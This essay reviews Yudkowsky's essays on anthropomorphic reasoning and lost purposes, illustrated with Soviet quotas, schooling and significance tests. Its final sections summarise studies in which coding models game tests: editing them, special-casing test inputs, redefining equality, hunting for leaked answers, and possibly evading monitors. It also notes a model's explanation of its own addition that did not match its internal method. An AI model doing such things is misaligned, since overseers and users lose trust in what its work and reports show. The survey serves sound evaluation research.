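Yudkowsky asks why nobody considered cannibalism beforehand. He asks the reader to imagine belonging to a tribe that will soon run short of food. A member might propose that each couple stop at one child. Nobody would propose that everyone have as many children as possible and then hunt down and eat each other's children, especially the girls, or that the tribe hop everywhere on one leg. These ideas would not occur to anyone, so the tribe would never consider and reject them.

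*Anthropomorphic Optimism* traces the habit of expecting human reasoning to the way brains search for solutions. Any real problem has far too many possible solutions for a brain to examine them all, so an efficient brain goes straight to those that rank high by its owner's preferences. This serves people well when they make their own plans. But a solution's rank depends on the process doing the ranking, and natural selection, which is an optimization process in Yudkowsky's sense, ranks only by which genes become more common. Genes for breeding freely and eating the neighbors' young would quickly replace genes for breeding less. The two look about equally simple as mutations, so selection is no more likely to reach the humane one first.

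The example is not ideal, since people have killed newborn girls in times of hardship. Yudkowsky's point is therefore a narrower one about a biologist in an armchair, who pictures foxes and rabbits as a small world that somebody ought to keep in order and will think of what a decent manager would do. Yudkowsky compares him to the owner of a model railroad who tinkers until everything runs nicely.

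In Yudkowsky's account, a biologist first likes the idea that predators restrain themselves, then looks for a reason why natural selection would make them do so, and settles on group selection. Hardly anyone reasons openly, "I would make predators restrain themselves, so evolution will too", which would be easy to correct. By the time the biologist states his case, he no longer mentions what he would do himself. When told that "evolution doesn't work like you", he can agree without giving up any of his argument, and he explains why foxes that hold back will be fitter by evolution's own standard. Yudkowsky reports the same experience with AI. When he tells people that an AI will not necessarily work as they do, they keep their conclusion and give a reason why any AI must reason their way.

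Yudkowsky attributes this readiness to tribal politics. Humans descend from people who could argue that the tribe's interest, and not just their own, required executing a hated rival. People argue best for what they honestly believe, so they came to believe sincerely that other people's goals, properly understood, support their own proposals. Such arguments can change what a tribe does but not which genes spread, because natural selection doesn't respond to argument. The evolutionary story is speculation, but the rest doesn't depend on it, since the habit can be seen today in committees that conclude their favorite plan serves every objective.

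Yudkowsky offers no letters or notebooks as evidence for his diagnosis that Wynne-Edwards started from a sense of beauty, and Wynne-Edwards supported his theory with many observations of animals. A conclusion that began as a wish may also be true. Yudkowsky concedes in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* that even if a lunatic suggests an answer, one should in principle be able to weigh the evidence for it neutrally. The case for foxes that restrain their breeding eventually included a condition that biologists could check, and they found that it was hard to meet. Suspicion about where an idea came from is a reason to make such a check, and to list the other ways a process might satisfy its criterion before settling on one, which would have revealed the possibility of cannibalism in the beetles.

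### Costumes, recipes and calculators

Yudkowsky gives a good reason for this habit in *Humans in Funny Suits*. A human brain is far too complicated to predict neuron by neuron, so people predict one another by using their own brains as a model. They imagine being angry, or believing what the other person believes, and notice what they would do. He calls this "empathic inference". It works because the two brains are built alike, and for most of human history people didn't need to predict any other kind of mind in such detail.

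Science fiction shows how empathy fails when people use it to imagine minds very different from their own. The title of "Humans in Funny Suits" refers to aliens who are people in costume, but Yudkowsky objects more to their human minds than to their human bodies. Even a creature of pure crystal is a human in a funny suit if it thinks like an English-speaker of about the year 2000. Yudkowsky found the Americans in *Psycho*, a film from 1960, stranger than most aliens on television. He expects an angry alien or AI on screen to make the human face for anger. Empathy doesn't help people notice the mistake, because they can't feel the lack of an emotion they have never had. An alien without a sense of humor would not understand what was going on in a Marx Brothers film, however good the jokes were.

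The missing understanding is easier to see with computers. In *Ghosts in the Machine* Yudkowsky repeats stories from tutors of beginning programmers. One student had to write a program to work out an oatmeal cookie recipe for any number of people. His first three lines told the computer to preheat the oven to 350, combine all the ingredients in a large bowl, and mix until smooth. Another student's program printed the total price of some apples and carrots before the lines that calculated it, so it always printed zero. He objected that the right solution was logical and that the computer should put the instructions in order. Both students were writing for an imaginary reader who would see what they meant. Yudkowsky calls this reader a ghost and answers that "the program is the AI". Whatever the machine does has to follow from the code and the data it takes in.

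He uses this against a common reaction to plans for a friendly AI, that an AI able to edit its own code will remove any constraints. He argues that the decision to remove them would have to come from the program itself, because there is no second, freer mind behind it that resents it. This is a sound reply to anyone who imagines the AI as a prisoner. But it doesn't show that constraints will last, since a program can compute that deleting a rule would serve its other goals. Whether it will do so depends on how it is built.

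Language models have made the students look less foolish. Somebody can now type a cookie recipe in plain English, ask for a program that scales it, and get one that works. A coding model also uses the comments in code, much as the first tutor's pupils expected Pascal to. The kind of system they imagined now exists, but it came from training, and so from a chain of causes that people started, as Yudkowsky said it must. He was wrong to add that a machine will not recognize what is obvious to its makers unless they know how to make it do so, because developers have trained models to recognize a great deal without knowing how the models do it.

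*Artificial Addition* illustrates the same problem with a parable about a world where people add by instinct and don't know how they do it. Their calculators store sums that experts have typed in by hand, for numbers from zero to one hundred, so a right answer depends on the understanding of the person who typed it in. A calculator returns an error for two hundred plus two hundred. The table already takes 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries, and every extension makes it much larger, whereas a child who knows the hundred sums of single digits and how to carry can add numbers of any length. The experts can't see that digits make addition easy because they treat "thirty-seven" as a label with no internal structure.

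Yudkowsky then has the inhabitants propose remedies that each parody something people said about AI. One wants more stored facts, one wants to copy evolution, and one has calculated from Moore's law that calculators will match the brain early one April morning in 2031. He writes that all of them are trying to get around their ignorance when they should be removing it. His example of removing it is the work of computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, but news of a small earthquake makes the burglar unlikely again. Researchers had devised dozens of special logics to capture such reasoning and kept patching them, until Pearl explained all of it at once with probabilistic networks.

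### Learning to add from text

Two of the proposals Yudkowsky mocked have since worked. One character wants a machine that understands natural language and can learn arithmetic by exploring the Web. Another wants to train neural networks to add "without we, our creators, ever understanding how they do arithmetic". Together, these are a fair description of how language models learned arithmetic, along with translation, programming and mathematics far beyond addition. A LessWrong post later said the essay had "aged not so well".

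In Yudkowsky's defense, nobody in 2007 could have built such a machine from the character's one sentence, and success required real discoveries about network design and training. But those discoveries were about how to make machines learn. Yudkowsky had asked for an insight into the thing to be learned, one that would make numbers, or thought, stop being mysterious to the builders, and they succeeded without it. His rule that "until you know your idea will work, it won't" is false as a general statement about engineering.

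His account of what a machine needs in order to add has held up better. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One set of internal components estimates that the answer is somewhere in the nineties. Another set responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and determines that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. The second set is a small lookup table, but it works on digits, so it applies to any pair of numbers with those endings. It also became active when the model had to work out the year of a journal article from the volume number. A machine that had only stored whole sums could not have reused part of its addition in this way. Training had produced the structure that the parable's experts overlooked, without anyone designing it.

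The same researchers asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. This doesn't match what the researchers had traced, but it is how people explain addition in the texts the model learned from. Someone who trusted the explanation, as he might trust a pupil's, would misunderstand how the model reached the right answer.

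Yet empathic inference should work better on a language model than on natural selection, because the model learned from things people wrote. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave the same moral dilemmas to several models and to samples of Americans. People tend to judge harm from doing nothing more leniently than harm from acting, and the models showed this tendency more strongly. Someone who knew human psychology would have predicted the tendency but not its strength. Most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers turned the question around for the same dilemma. The human participants showed no such pattern, and someone who imagined answering in the model's place would not have expected it. The researchers traced these biases more to the later training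 that turns a model into a chatbot than to the human text it first learned from.

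## The shoe factory and the loss of purpose

The shopper puts her car keys away when she learns that the supermarket has no chocolate, because she made the plan herself and remembers what it was for. In *Lost Purposes*, the last of the ten essays, Yudkowsky imagines the same errand split up among strangers. One of them earns money each time he opens a car door, because door openings are easy to count. He doesn't care whether the driver reaches the supermarket or whether anyone eats chocolate.

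Suppose the chocolate is worth $5 to the shopper and the supermarket has it nine times out of ten. Leaving aside the cost of the trip, opening the car door is worth $4.50 to her, but only because it helps her get the chocolate. Once she knows the shelves are empty, the door, the keys and the drive are worthless to her. The man paid 50 cents for each door he opens still earns his money. Somebody would have to notice the empty shelves and stop his pay, and that person's pay may also depend on the number of doors opened.

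Yudkowsky argues that organizations can reward today only what they can measure or write into a contract today. They therefore reward intermediate steps, but the rule that such a step leads to the goal is a leaky generalization. Each further link between an action and its goal loses some information about the goal and some of the incentive to reach it. Even one person can lose a purpose if the plan came from somebody else. A fencing pupil who was taught to parry may not know why the parry belongs at a certain moment, so he may not notice when it won't work.

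Similar ideas predate Yudkowsky's essays. The sociologist Robert Merton described how officials come to treat their rules as ends in themselves, which he called the displacement of goals. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target.

### Tiny shoes and thin glass

Yudkowsky describes two Soviet shoe factories, one that exceeded its quota by making lots of tiny shoes and another that reported cut but unassembled leather as shoes. He gives no source for either. The story of the unassembled leather appears in Meyer Kron's memoirs. The closest match for the tiny shoes is in Myles Kelleher's book *Social Problems in a Free Society*, which describes a factory that made 100,000 pairs of shoes for young boys instead of men's shoes because it could get more pairs, and a bonus, out of the same leather.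 Kelleher's account is secondhand, and small sizes were not always plentiful. The Press' *Shoe shop shelves bare* (1984) carried a Reuters report that the city of Kalinin had no sensible seasonal shoes for girls between 10 and 15, and few children's shoes of many other kinds.

Soviet glass is a better-documented case. *The Product Mix* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) recounts that planners in the early 1930s measured glass by weight, and factories made the thickest and heaviest sheets they could. Trouble with a new manufacturing process also favored thick glass. In April 1934 the government switched to square meters for window glass, and the sheets apparently kept getting thinner, down to about 2 millimeters. Around a third of the flat glass delivered to building sites arrived broken, partly because it was thin and partly because workers handled it carelessly.

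An invented example shows how a shoe quota could do the same. A factory receives 1,000 square meters of leather. A pair of adult shoes takes 0.25 square meters, and a pair for a small child takes 0.1. The town needs 3,400 adult pairs and 1,500 small pairs, which would use all the leather. The ministry, which counts only pairs, sets a quota of 6,000.

| Plan | Adult pairs | Small pairs | Pairs counted | Pairs somebody needs |
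|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the town | 3,400 | 1,500 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Just meets the quota | 2,666 | 3,334 | 6,000 | 4,166 |
| Highest count | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 |

The best plan for the town misses the quota by 1,100 pairs. A manager who only wants to avoid trouble makes some useless shoes, but still serves most of the town. If every pair above the quota earns a bonus, he makes only small shoes and leaves all the adults without any. As with the Outcome Pump, the harm depends on how strongly the rule rewards extremes.

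The ministry could set a separate quota for each size, but the manager could then skimp on glue and thread. In January 1957 a shoemaker wrote to *Pravda* that the industry was meeting its quantity targets while soles came off after a month and a half. Officials at one factory admitted the poor quality but blamed their raw materials. Nutter and colleagues warn that complaints in the Soviet press could be part of a campaign against a particular industry, so they are a poor guide to how common such failures were.

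The factory with the unassembled leather, unlike the one with the tiny shoes, lied about its output. In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2009) used Soviet archives to study such lies. Managers called the fictional goods in their reports *pripiski*, or "add-ons". In the four months from October 1946, courts heard 129 cases and convicted 242 of the 249 people accused. Local officials often had a reason to help, since their own promotion depended on the plan's success. This supports Yudkowsky's remark that superiors weren't interested in looking too hard. But Harrison concludes that undetected cheating was pervasive and low-level, so a factory that passed off heaps of leather as shoes was probably unusual.

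### Schools and significance tests

Yudkowsky's longest example is American schooling under the No Child Left Behind Act, a 2002 law that required regular tests in reading and mathematics. Politicians have to look busy to this year's voters, and officials have to show measurable progress this year. Committees that buy textbooks compare how many subjects each book covers, so publishers include as many as possible, and teachers get through less than a quarter of the book. The children affected by these decisions can't vote, pay or sit on the committees.

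Yudkowsky cites a study from the San Francisco Bay Area which found that 80% of kindergarten to fifth-grade teachers spent less than an hour a week on science. He also recalls, without a source, a school where students spent 40% of classroom time taking mandatory tests. A reader found that implausible because it would mean more than two hours of tests every day. The reader also thought dropping science was a poor way to raise even reading scores, because children understand more of what they read when they know more about the world.

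Another reader suggested tying teachers' pensions to what their pupils eventually earn. The reply was that earnings depend heavily on the economy, so teachers would learn little about their own work from the payment. In general, the closer a measure is to the final goal, the later it tends to come and the more it tends to reflect other causes.

The third case comes from science. Many journals expect a result with p < 0.05, meaning that if there were no real effect, data at least this striking would turn up less than 5% of the time. Yudkowsky mentions suggestions that most published medical findings are false anyway. To see how this could happen, suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right. About 45 of the 900 wrong ideas will pass the threshold by chance. If the studies are so small that they detect only a fifth of real effects, 20 right ideas will pass, and 69% of the positive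 findings will be false. Studies large enough to detect four-fifths of real effects would bring that down to 36%. But larger studies yield fewer publications for the same money, so a researcher who insists on them falls behind.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with physics journals, which he says require p < 0.0001, and suggests that they have some purpose besides publishing papers. A reader who did surgery on animals defended the looser threshold of 0.05. Measurements vary a great deal because each animal's nerves lie in a slightly different place and the electrodes need rebuilding after every few operations. Researchers may therefore accept 0.05 because a stricter threshold is impractical, while still keeping the purpose of their experiments in mind.

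### Why the wish seemed good

Yudkowsky calls bureaucrats "untrustworthy genies" because they don't share the values of the person making the wish. A law that requires higher scores is such a wish, and the officials who carry it out have no stake in whether a child learns science.

He sees the same mistake in people who propose goals for an imagined AI. They offer one wish after another, sometimes with many patches, but don't ask why each wish seems good to them or whether the AI would judge it the same way. Somebody who proposes "make people happy" is probably picturing friends, good work and healthy children. She approves of the wish because of those pictures, which come from her own values, but the wish itself contains only the three words. Yudkowsky compares overlooking the source of that approval to watching a ball bounce without looking back to see where it bounced from.

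### Waste that may be worth having

In a comment on the essay, Hanson warned against concluding too quickly that an organization has lost its purpose, since it may have a different one. Schools might exist to sort students by ability. This would explain why Yudkowsky's student has to take a class in 12th-century knitting patterns to get a degree, since employers can learn something about a person who finishes a dull course. Others in the thread answered that sorting doesn't require years in a classroom, and suggested that schools also exist to look after children and teach them to comply. So an outsider can't conclude from waste alone that an organization has lost its purpose. But parents want their children to learn, and a school that sorts pupils well but teaches them little still fails those parents.

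Another reader objected that large organizations may be worth their waste. Programmers never remove every bug, yet they keep writing software because computers are so much faster than people. The reader favored keeping the laws and institutions that leave people better off overall, and testing and revising them often, but conceded that a school system is much harder to test than a program. Yudkowsky's examples can't refute this argument, because they show losses without weighing them against gains. They also don't support his claim that complexity is the worst "metathreat" to a complex civilization.

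Yudkowsky ends by saying that a strong abhorrence of lost purposes has driven his life, and that he hopes others can learn it as a skill. In July 2011 a LessWrong user argued that abhorrence is the wrong thing to learn, because people avoid thoughts that usually make them feel bad, so somebody who hates lost purposes will stop noticing his own. The user wanted an attitude toward lost purposes that resembles curiosity toward ignorance, and suggested expecting them in any complicated plan, as programmers expect bugs. This doesn't affect Yudkowsky's diagnosis, and it is probably better advice for anyone who works in an organization they can't change.

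### Models that pass the test without doing the task

AI developers face the organization's problem when they train a model to write software. They want programs that work, but passing tests is a measure they can reward more easily. Reward hacking is scoring well on such a measure without doing the task it stands for.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models cheat by making honest success impossible. They altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer was 2 but the altered test required 3. They told the models to prioritize the instructions and leave the tests unchanged, so any pass counted as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software projects when a single expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter, self-contained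 problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

These rates don't show how often models cheat when an honest solution exists. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The independent evaluator METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (November 2026) tested models in a setting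 where the answer could not leak. Nearly all of them still looked for it, for example in the project's history, mostly on the hardest problems.

Countermeasures vary a lot in their effect. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero but also made the models worse at honest tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from using other tricks. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict instruction. On the larger tasks, letting a model flag the problem for a human and quit cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

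Merely asking for honesty seems to achieve less. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, reports a 2025 METR test in which a model cheated 80% of the time. It still cheated 80% of the time when told "Please do not cheat", and 95% of the time when asked to use methods the designer had likely intended. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is loose, but the instructions that worked best gave the model an acceptable alternative to passing.

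Studies seem to disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. ImpossibleBench found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It showed coding agents tests of single features and withheld tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but weaker models' scores dropped more on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorized the test inputs. But the gap between the two scores also includes honest mistakes, which better programmers make less often, so the two studies may not conflict.

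### When the tests are wrong

A measure can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding models, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, and a program grades each proposed change by running tests. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 because, according to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that many of the tests OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions. A model can pass such a test only by guessing what the test's author had in mind or by remembering the answer, so a model with a higher score may be less skilled.

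OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that many of the benchmark's tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. Another evaluator had already stopped using SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Passing a sound test doesn't make a change useful either. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed changes that had passed and would have rejected many of them. Grading changes on whether a maintainer would accept them comes closer to what developers want, but approval is still a measure, and a model could learn to write changes that only look acceptable.

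### Managers and models

Yudkowsky blames lost purposes on the long chain between an action and its goal. The models in ImpossibleBench could see both the instructions and the tests that contradicted them, so no information about the goal was lost. His contrast between a single mind that keeps its purpose and an organization that loses it doesn't apply to them. Their failure comes from training, where developers reward passing the test instead of writing a working program. Gui argues that models learned to hunt for answers by training in environments that leaked them.

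Training also changes the model itself, so a model that learns to cheat can keep cheating on tasks where cheating isn't rewarded. The bonus didn't change the factory manager in this way. He wanted an income and a quiet life before anyone set him a quota, and under a better rule he could have gone back to making proper shoes.

On the other hand, a developer can give the same model the same task a hundred times under different instructions, which no planner could do with a manager. The results are useful only if the model doesn't learn to hide what it does. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught Sol's misbehavior, but warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might simply be better at evading the monitors. Like the Soviet officials, developers may have a reason not to look too hard, since high scores help sell models. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its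 evaluation of Sol, although it says the review did not change its conclusions.
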